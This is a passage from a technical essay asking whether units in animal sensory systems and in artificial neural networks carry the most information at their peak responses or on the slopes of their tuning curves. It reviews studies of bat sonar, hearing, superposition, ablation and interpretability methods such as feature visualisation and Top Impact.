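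Obstacles also affect the bats' aim. In *Active Control of Acoustic Field-of-View in a Biosonar System*, Yovel, Falk and colleagues (2011) had five bats fly between two nets to reach the sphere. The bats pointed the two clicks further apart than when the sphere was alone in the room, which placed the sphere about 2.5° beyond the steepest part of each beam. They also clicked more loudly. The researchers suggest that the bats gave up some accuracy to keep track of the poles holding the nets. Even without the nets, the wide angle between clicks could partly serve to scan a larger area, but that would not explain why the target lay so close to the steepest part of each beam.

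### Locating sounds by their delay between the ears

In hearing, the most useful arrangement of peaks depends on the size of the animal's head. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and many auditory neurons respond more strongly to some delays than to others. For a pure tone, the response rises and falls roughly once per cycle of the sound, so the curve is steepest about a quarter of a cycle from its peak. The table compares that quarter cycle with the approximate longest delay each animal's head produces, in microseconds (millionths of a second).

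| Animal and sound frequency | Distance from peak to steepest point | Longest natural delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbil, 500 Hz | 500 µs | 130 µs |
| Human, 200 Hz | 1,250 µs | 700 µs |
| Human, 1,000 Hz | 250 µs | 700 µs |
| Barn owl, 5,000 Hz | 50 µs | 250 µs |

If a gerbil's neuron had its peak at zero delay, its response to a 500 Hz tone would fall by only about 4% as the source moved from straight ahead to one side. If the peak were at 500 µs, a delay that the gerbil's head never produces, the response would vary between 30% and 70% of its maximum, and the curve would be steepest for sounds straight ahead.

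Harper and McAlpine (2004) calculated which set of peaks would encode an animal's natural delays most accurately. For small heads or low frequencies, the best solution was close to two groups of neurons with peaks outside the natural range, one on each side. This matched recordings from small mammals. For large heads or high frequencies, it was an even spread of peaks across the natural range, as in the barn owl. For humans, the best solution changed from two groups below about 400 Hz to an even spread above it. At 400 Hz, a quarter of a cycle is 625 µs, nearly the longest delay a human head produces.

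With two groups, an animal can't identify the location from the most active neuron, because no natural sound reaches any neuron's peak. It has to use the flanks, probably by comparing the two groups, since a louder sound could also raise either group's response. The calculation explains why this arrangement would be useful, but not how the brain reads it.

The owl's midbrain contains a map of space in which each neuron responds to sounds from one small region. This map is compatible with the use of slopes, because the neurons' response curves have flanks as well as peaks in every direction. A barn owl laboratory at the University of Oregon measured one such neuron's responses in steps of 1° and calculated how well it could separate two sounds 3° apart, the smallest horizontal separation that owls can detect. The neuron did best where its curve was steepest, and worst near the peak and where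 it hardly responded. The steepest parts were also best for separations from 1° to 10°.

### Where animals follow the peak

The fruit bats' response to the reflecting board suggests that animals use the peak when the hard part is detecting something at all. The bats also narrowed the angle between their clicks when the sphere was missing and they had to search for it, which concentrated the sound ahead of them. *Dominant Glint Based Prey Localization in Horseshoe Bats* shows a similar trade-off in its analysis of how another bat, *Micronycteris microtis*, could locate prey. Weak echoes are easiest to locate from the central region, where the bat's sonar is most sensitive, but strong echoes are easier to locate from the periphery.

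Learning to detect something can also affect neurons much less selectively than learning a fine discrimination does. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, monkeys learned to detect camouflaged contours, and the effects of learning appeared at V4 recording sites whether or not they were selective for orientation.

Slopes matter in vision, hearing and sonar, and probably in the control of movement, but the evidence that animals exploit them is uneven. For smell, the only example Yovel and colleagues could give was fruit fly larvae, which seem to follow an odour along a path between its strongest point and its steepest edge. Even among bats, the fruit bat may be unusual. Most echolocating bats produce their calls in the larynx instead of clicking the tongue, and the ones researchers have tested point the centre of the beam at the target. But those tests used small targets that were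 hard to detect, and Yovel and colleagues predict that these bats would also aim off-axis at a large target with a strong echo.

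## Does the argument carry over to units in artificial networks?

The slope argument depends on noisy responses, a response curve that is flat at its top, and a reason to distinguish nearby values of an ordered property, such as an angle. Artificial networks may not meet these conditions. Their units usually have no noise, their response curves often have no flat top, and many of the properties researchers look for in them are either present or absent.

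### A network needs a stated source of noise

If a unit always gives the same response to the same input, its Fisher information is infinite wherever the curve has any slope. Even a very shallow flank would then separate two inputs perfectly.

Mutual information has a similar problem. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that in a noiseless network with smooth, always-rising units, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if inputs vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite list, it equals the entropy of the inputs for almost any weights. They therefore added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit. Small networks that classify handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2,200 when it was 0.5. A network can work with some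 noise, but the researcher has to choose how much to add.

In a network that runs without added noise, the natural candidates for a source of effective noise are variation in other properties of the input, interference from other features, and rounding. The informative range lies in a different part of the response curve for each source.

### Other properties of the input

Suppose a unit's average activation is a bell-shaped function of edge angle, with a peak of 1 and a width (standard deviation) of 20°. If the effective noise across a set of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.05 at every angle, the best point is one width from the peak, as in the earlier example with constant noise, and the activation there is 0.61. Suppose contrast also varies, scaling each response up or down by about 20%. This adds the most noise where the response is strongest, so the best point moves to 31°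 from the peak, where the activation is 0.30.

A unit's informative range depends partly on the dataset, so it can change even when the unit doesn't. A researcher studying natural images or text would therefore have to specify the dataset along with the activation values.

A later layer may be able to remove the effect of contrast by comparing units with different tuning, as in Regan and Beverley's models, but someone looking at only one unit can't.

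### Interference between features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes superposition as a model encoding more features than it has neurons. The features' directions in activation space then can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and xᵢ its strength, the reading is

xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

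where the sum runs over the other features j. The sum is the interference. If the other features have nothing to do with the property under study, the interference has the same spread everywhere along the response curve, and the curve is most informative where it is steepest.

Rectified linear units (ReLUs) complicate the argument. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that a ReLU turns symmetric interference into a one-sided drift, because it cuts off negative sums and leaves only the positive errors. If the interference is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average activation for an absent feature is still about 0.4σ. Some weak activations therefore come from interference rather than from the feature.

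Weak activations can still help with fine discrimination. If the sum without interference lies exactly at the unit's threshold, the response carries 82% as much information about a small change in the sum as it does far above the threshold. This falls to 47% at one σ below the threshold and 13% at two σ below. The response still carries information there because interference sometimes pushes the sum over the threshold, and how often it does so depends on the input.

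Real interference may be quite unlike Gaussian noise. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute a separate function for each of 100 inputs, each active only 2% of the time. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. When one of a neuron's inputs is active, the others are therefore all inactive about 82% of the time. Otherwise, another input with a similar weight is also active and can change the neuron's activation greatly. The network also makes every active output somewhat too small, which limits leakage into the inactive ones.

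Interference can even help. In an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) studied in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference from related words improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of the samples that contained it. A negative bias helps prevent false positives when only the related words appear, but it also weakens the reconstruction of "Christmas" in unusual contexts. Because this interference is correlated with the feature, it would be wrong to treat it as independent noise.

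### Rounding

Computers store activations with limited precision, and the order of additions can affect how the results round. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect in three language models by changing only the number of inputs processed together. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the activations after the prompt shifted by about 1% in the two larger models and 0.5% in the smallest. In float16, which stores three more binary digits of precision, the shifts in the two larger models were about one-eighth as large. The shifts were largest along the directions in which the activations varied most, as expected if rounding error grows with the size of a number.

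Error proportional to the activation would make the tail of a bell-shaped curve more informative, as in the extreme case that Abbott and Dayan analysed. This holds only up to a point, because a weak activation can be the small difference between two large numbers, and their rounding errors then remain in the result.

Rounding error is usually too small to matter much here. For the edge unit above, constant rounding noise of 1% of the peak gives a threshold of 0.33° at the steepest point, compared with 1.6° for variation between photographs. Rounding matters when a decision is already very close. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the number of inputs altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs differed.

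Rounding a model's weights is different because it happens once and changes the response curve itself. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) compared sparse features before and after weight rounding. Six-bit rounding degraded 48.7% of the features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their activations still correlated with the original ones, but too weakly to treat them as the same features. Someone who used the original model's feature labels would see this as noise, although the rounded model always responds the same way to the same input.

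### Where a peak comes from

The second condition was a flat top. A ReLU computes

r = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the vector of its inputs, w its weights and b its bias. If x moves along the direction of w, the activation rises in a straight line once it is above zero, with a slope equal to the length of w. It never levels off. With constant noise, an activation of 10 separates nearby inputs exactly as well as an activation of 1. The flank argument gives no reason to prefer middling activations for a property that varies along this direction.

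For any other property s, the slope is w · dx/ds, where dx/ds is the direction in which the inputs move as s changes. A straight path through activation space produces only a ramp. A peak occurs when the path curves, heading towards w and then turning away. The slope is zero at the turning point because the path there is at right angles to w.

Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, fixed the total energy of their stimuli, partly because raising contrast is an uninteresting way to get a stronger response. Stimuli of equal energy lie on a sphere. On that sphere, a unit that only takes a weighted sum of its inputs responds most strongly to the stimulus that matches its weights, and its response falls off as the cosine of the angle from that stimulus. The same unit's response curve would be a straight line if the experimenter varied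 contrast instead.

A deeper unit's response doesn't fall off evenly in all directions from its preferred stimulus. Tsai and Cox searched for the inputs that produced the highest and lowest responses at several distances from that stimulus. In one of their illustrations, a unit tuned to stripes at 45° keeps responding when the stripes shift sideways but responds less when they rotate, so its curve has flanks for orientation and almost none for position.

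Ordered properties that could give units such flanks occur in trained networks. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for the properties that account for most of the variation in the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Using an automatic method, they recovered edge angle, edge frequency and all the other properties they had expected from an earlier manual study. They judged the matches by eye, and acknowledge that people are more likely to notice a property they are already looking for. The character count described earlier is an ordered property in language models.

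### Four units reading a circle

A small example shows how ReLUs can share out the information about an angle. Let the angle θ place a point on a circle of radius 1 in a two-dimensional activation space, at (cos θ, sin θ). Four ReLUs have weights of length 1 pointing towards 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each responds as the positive part of a cosine:

rᵢ = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ))

where θᵢ is the unit's preferred angle. The size of its slope is |sin(θ − θᵢ)| while it is active, so the slope is zero at the peak and steepest where the response begins.

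Add independent noise with the same standard deviation σ to every unit's output. Between 0° and 90°, only two units are active, and the Fisher information is

J = (sin² θ + cos² θ) / σ² = 1/σ²

The first term comes from the unit tuned to 0° and the second from the unit tuned to 90°. The sum of the two terms is constant.

| Angle | Activation of the 0° unit | Its share of the information | Activation of the 90° unit | Its share of the information |
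|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 100% |
| 15° | 0.97 | 7% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 25% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 75% | 0.87 | 25% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

The first row is for a small increase in angle from 0°. For a small decrease, the unit tuned to 270° switches on and supplies the information instead. With σ = 0.05, the threshold is 2.9° at every angle.

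At 15°, a unit at about a quarter of its maximum supplies 93% of the information, while the one beside it, which looks nearly saturated, supplies almost none. Some very weak activations are also informative here, not only those in the middle of the range. The cricket's four wind-sensitive neurons are arranged similarly.

The total information is constant only for this kind of noise. If the noise enters before the rectification, as interference does, then at each preferred angle two units are at their activation thresholds and both carry information. The discrimination threshold falls to about 2.2° at those angles and stays at 2.9° halfway between them. If the noise is proportional to the activation, the total information is lowest at the halfway points.

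The radius of the circle might also vary, for example with the contrast of an edge. At an angle of 0°, the unit tuned to 0° then carries all the information about the radius and none about the angle. Its strongest activations are therefore uninformative only about the angle, the property for which its response peaks.

### Ordered properties and yes-or-no concepts

A concept such as "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge" is either present or absent. Unlike an angle, it has no intermediate values over which a unit's response curve could slope. Detecting such a concept is coarse discrimination, for which the peak of the curve is best.

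The case for studying the top of the range is stronger when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs in one in 1,000 tokens, and a unit's activation averages 0 without it and 4 with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. (For simplicity, this unit can go negative.) The chance that the concept is present is 5% at an activation of 3, 75% at 4, and over 99% at 5. A researcher who wants to know what the unit detects should start with its strongest activations, because intermediate ones mostly come from the far more numerous inputs without the concept.

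Experiments can partly settle whether a given sparse feature is ordered or yes-or-no. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced features to be either 0 or 1. Inserting these binary features into the model harmed its predictions more than inserting ordinary sparse features did, which suggests that activation strength carries information the model needs. The binary features were easier to explain on average, but when the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary ones were slightly easier to explain. Some of the binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning.

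So activation strength carries information useful to the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information is the degree of the labelled concept or something unrelated. Quirke and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that information usually found in weak activations moves into the very frequent binary features.

Even a yes-or-no classification has difficult cases, and there slopes matter again. A handwritten digit can lie anywhere between a clear 4 and a clear 9. If P is the probability that an input at position s along this path is a 9, the Fisher information about the class is

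P′(s)² / (P(s) · (1 − P(s)))

For an S-shaped (logistic) P, this quantity is highest where P is one half. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that optimal training makes a layer's own Fisher information follow the same quantity. The layer becomes more sensitive near the boundary between classes and less sensitive well inside them. The theory assumes wide layers or weak noise, and the paper illustrates it with artificial data and handwritten digits. The greatest sensitivity can lie slightly to one side of the boundary if one class is more variable than the other.

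The strongest activations of a unit that signals "9" are a good guide to what it detects, while small changes in an ambiguous digit show up in its intermediate activations.

### From the unit to the output

All these slopes measure how the unit's activation changes with the input. The slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation is a separate quantity, as in the earlier example of a later unit that levels off. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) describes directions in a layer that have no effect on the output.

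Many researchers estimate how much a unit matters from the output-side slope, which is the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation. A common form of gradient-based attribution multiplies this slope by the activation. The product approximates the effect of ablating the unit to zero, and calculating it takes much less compute than ablating every unit in turn. The approximation is exact when the output is a straight-line function of the activation, but saturation can make it badly wrong.

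Suppose a later unit computes y = min(r, 1), so that it rises with r and then levels off.

| Activation r | Slope of y | Activation times slope | Actual effect of ablating to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Attribution gives the strong activation a score of zero, although removing it has twice the effect of removing the middling one. Someone who used this score to survey activation ranges would conclude that only middling activations matter. Averaging the slope as r rises from 0 to 2 gives 0.5, and multiplying that by 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

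Ablating units one at a time can also miss their contribution to a saturated output. If y = min(a + b, 1), where a and b are the activations of two units and both equal 1, the slope of y with respect to each is zero. Removing either unit leaves y at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

Language models also saturate at their output, where a function called softmax converts scores into probabilities for the next token. The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own score is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. *FishBack* (2026) carries this sensitivity back through the layers:

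G(l) = Aᵀ · G(l + 1) · A

Here G(l) measures how strongly small changes at layer l affect the output probabilities, and A is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes from layer l to the next. When the model is nearly certain of its answer, the sensitivity is close to zero at the output and tends to be small in earlier layers too. The units that made the model certain may then appear unimportant.

### Measuring discriminability in deep networks

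Researchers have applied Fisher information to whole layers since at least 2017, when Berardino, Ballé and colleagues published *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They treated a layer's activations as average responses and assumed Gaussian noise of equal size on every unit. The Fisher information is then JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian from the image's pixels to the layer. Its eigenvectors are patterns to add to the image. Among patterns of equal size, the one with the largest eigenvalue changes the layer most, and the one with the smallest changes it least.

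To test these patterns as predictions of what people notice, Berardino and colleagues measured how strong each one had to be for people to detect it 75% of the time. Early layers of VGG16, an image classifier, predicted human sensitivity better than later layers did. Simple models of early vision that adjust to local brightness or contrast predicted it better than any layer of VGG16.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to many networks at once by finding the two distortions on which the networks' relative sensitivities differ most. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured parts of an image, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth parts. When the set included networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the distortions instead separated the networks by how they were trained. Feather and colleagues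 acknowledge that they assumed the noise and that their results are guaranteed only for extremely small changes.

A more recent version makes both the property and the noise explicit. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) first choose which changes in the stimulus count, such as changes to a grating, then average the discriminability of those changes over many stimuli. The formula includes a noise covariance, so it can account for noise that units share. The measure matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks with 93.8% accuracy, slightly below the 94.4% reached by a standard comparison of activation patterns. Its advantage is that researchers can use it to ask about a particular property.

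Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, combine input-side and output-side slopes. They compare two images by their features in an early layer of a vision model, but keep only the directions that most affect the model's final output. Of 384 directions, 64 account for 76.5% of the output's sensitivity. On one standard set of distorted images, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.784 with all directions weighted equally to 0.850 with only the selected directions.

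One pair of distortions shows why the selection helps. JPEG compression and colour noise changed an image's pixels by nearly the same amount, but people rated the compressed version much worse. The selected directions contained 14.3% of the squared change that compression caused in the early layer, but only 6.4% of the squared change from colour noise. Colour noise moved the early features mostly in directions that had little effect on the output.

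These studies support the premise that local slopes in deep networks can be measured and are relevant to discrimination. They don't show that intermediate activations are the informative ones, because they sum sensitivity over a whole layer rather than sorting it by each unit's activation. A researcher could test this with the same Jacobians by calculating each unit's squared slope for a chosen property at every activation level and dividing it by the effective noise measured at that level.

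Such a test would still apply only to small changes. In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) added random perturbations of increasing size to images and compared the change in a network's output features with the change its slopes predicted. The two agreed for the smallest perturbations. In every trained network, the ratio of actual to predicted change then rose to a peak and fell as the perturbations grew. Networks with random weights or trained on random labels had no comparable peak. Training against adversarial examples moved the peak to perturbations 10 to 30 times larger, mainly because it made the slopes much smaller. Random perturbations may not resemble any natural change in an image, so the distance over which slopes remain reliable for a property such as edge angle would need to be measured separately.

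## How much of a vision unit's role do its strongest activations reveal?

Most descriptions of vision units come from a tiny fraction of the images that activate them. A strong response usually has a large effect on the network's output, but strong responses are rare, and most of a unit's total effect comes from weaker ones. A description based on the strong responses also fits the weaker ones for some units but fails badly for others.

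### Where the descriptions come from

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, is Erhan's method of adjusting an image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes a typical version. The program starts with random noise, and it shifts and rotates the image while adjusting it, because the result might otherwise be an unrecognisable pattern that happens to excite the unit. An extra term in the objective keeps the images in a batch from looking alike. The researchers tuned that term so that each batch activated the unit at least as strongly as any image in the dataset. Such images therefore illustrate the top of the unit's natural range, or a point beyond it.

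Activation maximisation is meant to isolate what the unit responds to. If a unit detects feathers, its top photographs will probably show whole birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the sky matter. But a higher activation doesn't guarantee a clearer image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain area that responds to faces, the image with the highest activation did not show the clearest face.

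Other methods use real images. MILAN describes a unit from the 15 images that activate it most, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*). Those are 0.03% and 0.2% of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Network Dissection (2017) looks at every image but marks only the positions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, so an activation just below that threshold counts the same as zero. It then compares the marked areas with areas that people have labelled with a concept, dividing the overlap by the combined area.

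### Curve detectors across their whole range

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a good test of these descriptions because in 2020 researchers measured their responses at every activation level. Each neuron responds to curved lines with a particular orientation. When the researchers rotated curves through all orientations, each neuron had a bell-shaped response curve, and as one neuron stopped responding, the next one started. The family therefore resembles the population codes described earlier.

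Activation maximisation always produced curves for these neurons. To find out what weaker activations meant, one of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. For the neuron they studied most closely, the strongest activations came from clear curves in the preferred orientation. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or interrupted by an angle. Activations near zero, measured before the ReLU removed negative values, came mostly from straight lines, with some from curves about 45° from the preferred orientation. The most negative activations came from curves rotated even further.

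The top images correctly showed what kind of thing this neuron responds to, and its weaker responses were a natural extension of the stronger ones. But the top images did not show how the response falls off. As with the faint and bold edges earlier, a middling activation could mean either that a curve was too flat or that it was slightly rotated.

The neuron was active at only 11% of image positions, and usually weakly. Strong activations were too rare to see on an ordinary histogram. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation value by its frequency to roughly estimate how much that value contributes to the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the remainder was probably mislabelled, because many images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves.

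The response was also less smooth than an average tuning curve suggests. Barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. Fisher information calculated from the average curve would not reflect this irregularity.

### Setting every channel of ResNet-50 to zero

Oikarinen and Weng measured directly how much different activation levels matter to a network's output. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and ablated its channels one at a time by setting the activation to zero. After each ablation they ran the network on the ImageNet validation images and compared its predictions with the originals. The impact of a unit on an image x is

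I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

ΔAcc(x) compares accuracy with and without the unit. It is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the unit, negative if it does so only without it, and zero otherwise. ΔL(x) is the loss (a measure of prediction error) with the unit minus the loss without it. Both are fractions of the network's total over all images. A positive impact means the unit helped.

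They then ranked the images by the unit's activation, averaged over all positions in the image, and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top of the ranking:

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top fraction β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

They call this Top Impact, or TI(β). If every image had the same impact, TI(β) would equal β. Averaged over all units, the top 0.2% of images accounted for 1.52% of the impact, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. The table splits these cumulative figures into bands.

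| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 2% to 10% | 21% | 2.7 |
| 10% to 50% | 46% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 23% | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a unit's strongest activations account for only a very small part of what it does. This is true of their combined contribution, but each image in the top 0.2% matters about 7.6 times as much as an average image and 17 times as much as one in the bottom half. The band from 10% to 50% contributes the most in total mainly because it contains 200 times as many images as the top 0.2%.

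The strongest activations matter more in later layers. In the first convolutional layer, an image in the top 0.2% has only 1.6 times the average impact. The ratio rises to 2.3, 2.9, 6.8 and 10 in the four groups of layers that follow. This may be because early units detect simple patterns such as edges, which nearly every photograph contains, while later units respond to rarer things.

A description based on a unit's top images can be accurate even if those images account for only a small share of the unit's impact. If a unit's top 100 images all show curves, and its other responses are to fainter curves, then "curve detector" describes the other 98% of its impact too. Top Impact measures how much of a unit's impact lies outside the images that researchers usually inspect, but not whether those images are misleading.

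### The choice of baseline

A simple model gives almost the same averages. Its assumptions are that a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, so stronger activations are rarer, and that the effect of ablation is proportional to how much it changes the activation. The positive activations of the curve detector above did follow an exponential distribution. In the final layer of ResNet-50, ablating a channel changes each class's score by exactly the channel's average activation times a fixed weight. The table compares the model's predictions with the measurements, and also includes its predictions for ablation that replaces each activation with the unit's mean instead of zero.

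| Images included | Measured, set to zero | Model, set to zero | Model, set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 33% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% | 53% |

The close match could be partly a coincidence, since the measured figures average over layers that differ a lot. But it suggests that the strongest activations account for a small share of the impact mostly because they are rare, and that a given amount of activation matters about equally at every level.

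The baseline, the value to which ablation sets an activation, hardly affects the predicted share of the strongest activations but greatly affects that of the middling ones. Activations between the top 10% and the top 50% have a share of 52% if the baseline is zero and 22% if it is the mean. Ablating to the mean barely changes activations already near it, so they appear unimportant. The bottom half's share rises from 15% with a zero baseline to 47% with a mean baseline.

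Zero is a natural baseline for a unit that is usually silent, but not for one that is always somewhat active. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suggest that ablation does harm both by removing the information the unit carried and by putting later layers in an unusual state. To reduce the second harm, they propose setting each neuron to its most common value. They compared this with setting neurons to zero, to their mean, or to the values they take on a random input.

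The researchers ablated half of the attention neurons in a vision transformer that originally classified 80% of images correctly. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 49% with any of the three fixed values, and to 39% with random-pixel inputs. The choice of fixed value made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, so the three values are usually similar. The experiment doesn't show which baseline is best for ResNet-50 channels whose mean is well above zero, or how the damage varies with activation level.

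### Noise in the impact scores

Top Impact adds up absolute effects, so small changes in opposite directions accumulate instead of cancelling. Suppose ablating a unit raises the loss by 0.5 on each of its 100 strongest images and changes it by 0.01 on each of 40,000 others, upwards for half and downwards for the rest. The unit's net benefit comes entirely from the 100 strongest images, but their Top Impact, counting only the loss, is 11%.

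Accuracy adds to this problem because a classification is either right or wrong. If a network's two best guesses are almost tied, removing a weakly active unit can reverse them. Suppose a network classifies 40,000 of the 50,000 images correctly and has an average loss of 0.8. If one reversal makes a correct answer wrong, accuracy falls by the same proportion as the loss would rise if the correct class's probability for one image dropped from 50% to 18%, even if the reversal hardly changed the probabilities.

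Impact also differs from discriminability, because ablation removes the whole activation instead of changing it slightly. Oikarinen and Weng's results are good evidence that weaker activations affect the output, but they don't test the slope argument.

### Explaining the whole range at once

To test whether descriptions of the strongest activations also fit the rest, Oikarinen and Weng asked how well a description predicts a unit's activation on new images. They also proposed a different kind of description, the linear explanation, which is a weighted sum of concepts such as

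activation ≈ w₁ · P(dog) + w₂ · P(pet)

where P(dog) is the probability that the image contains a dog. They obtain these probabilities either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. A fitting procedure selects at most ten concepts and sets their weights to predict the activation across all training images, including those where the unit is hardly active. It adds a concept only if that noticeably improves the prediction. Descriptions of channels in ResNet-50's final layer used four to five concepts on average.

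A second, larger SigLIP model then used only the description to estimate the unit's activation on 10,000 held-out images. The table shows the average correlation between its estimates and the real activations for the final layer of ResNet-50. It also shows an ablation score, which measures how well the network performs when the estimates replace the real activations. Perfect estimates would score 1, and always using the mean activation would score 0.

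| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation, labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The comparison favours linear explanations because the researchers both fitted and tested them on the whole activation range. In ResNet-50, linear explanations also contain more concepts than the others, but length can't fully explain their higher scores. In one vision transformer, linear explanations with fewer than two concepts on average still reached a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. Using related SigLIP models to write and test the descriptions also helped linear explanations, but they still scored higher than the others when the researchers tested them with an older model.

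Even the best method, with a correlation of 0.38, explains only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the descriptions and the simulator could both improve, but think that much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple description. Some neurons do have one, and the best correlations in the vision transformer were above 0.9.

Channel 140 in the final layer responds to different types of birds at different activation levels, so "bird" is a fair description throughout. Channel 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones, and the top-image methods found only the snow and skiing role. Other researchers have divided each neuron's activation range into five bands and described each band separately. This would also reveal a second role, but Oikarinen and Weng consider the resulting 15 concepts per neuron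 too hard to understand.

### What people learn from extreme images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) also tested whether extreme images help people predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. They were right 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% after seeing synthetic ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts did no better than beginners.

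The two new photographs also came from the extremes, so participants only had to tell the most activating images from the least activating ones. We would expect the peak to be enough for such a coarse discrimination. Borowski and colleagues raise the concern that extreme images might miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder test of whether people can tell which part of an image causes a unit's response. The researchers made two versions of a strongly activating photograph, each with a different area covered by a plain square in the average colour of the pixels it hid. Participants judged which version would activate the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time after seeing either synthetic or natural example images,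 and 60% of the time with no examples. Seeing extreme images therefore improved accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the maxima of a function don't generally determine the rest of it.

### Slightly less extreme images

The 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units from nine vision models with the two-photograph task. With natural example images, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and newer or larger models were no easier to understand than InceptionV1.

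For two of the models, both versions of ResNet-50, the researchers then used less extreme photographs but kept the same extreme examples. They drew the more activating photograph from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the less activating one from the corresponding low percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and fell further as the photographs became less extreme. With synthetic examples, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that people found easy with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

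This is the most direct evidence that people learn little about a unit's general behaviour from its top images. But the harder photographs may contain the relevant feature in a smaller or fainter form, so a participant could know what the unit detects and still fail to spot it, just as the hand-labelling missed subtle curves. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show people examples from the same activation range as the test photographs.

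Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the test was unfair because weaker activations might have a different cause. They argue against a different cause because the activations of the units they plotted form a single hump that tapers off smoothly. That is weak evidence, since the activations from a unit's two roles could overlap and form one smooth hump. If many units resemble channel 136, the drop in accuracy reflects a real change in what those units respond to.

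The drop also occurs without human participants. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced people with a program that chose the photograph most similar to the top images. Its accuracy fell as the photographs produced less extreme activations, both for single neurons and for directions that combined several neurons. The directions were more predictable at every level of difficulty, so part of the problem comes from using single neurons as units.

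### Newer vision models

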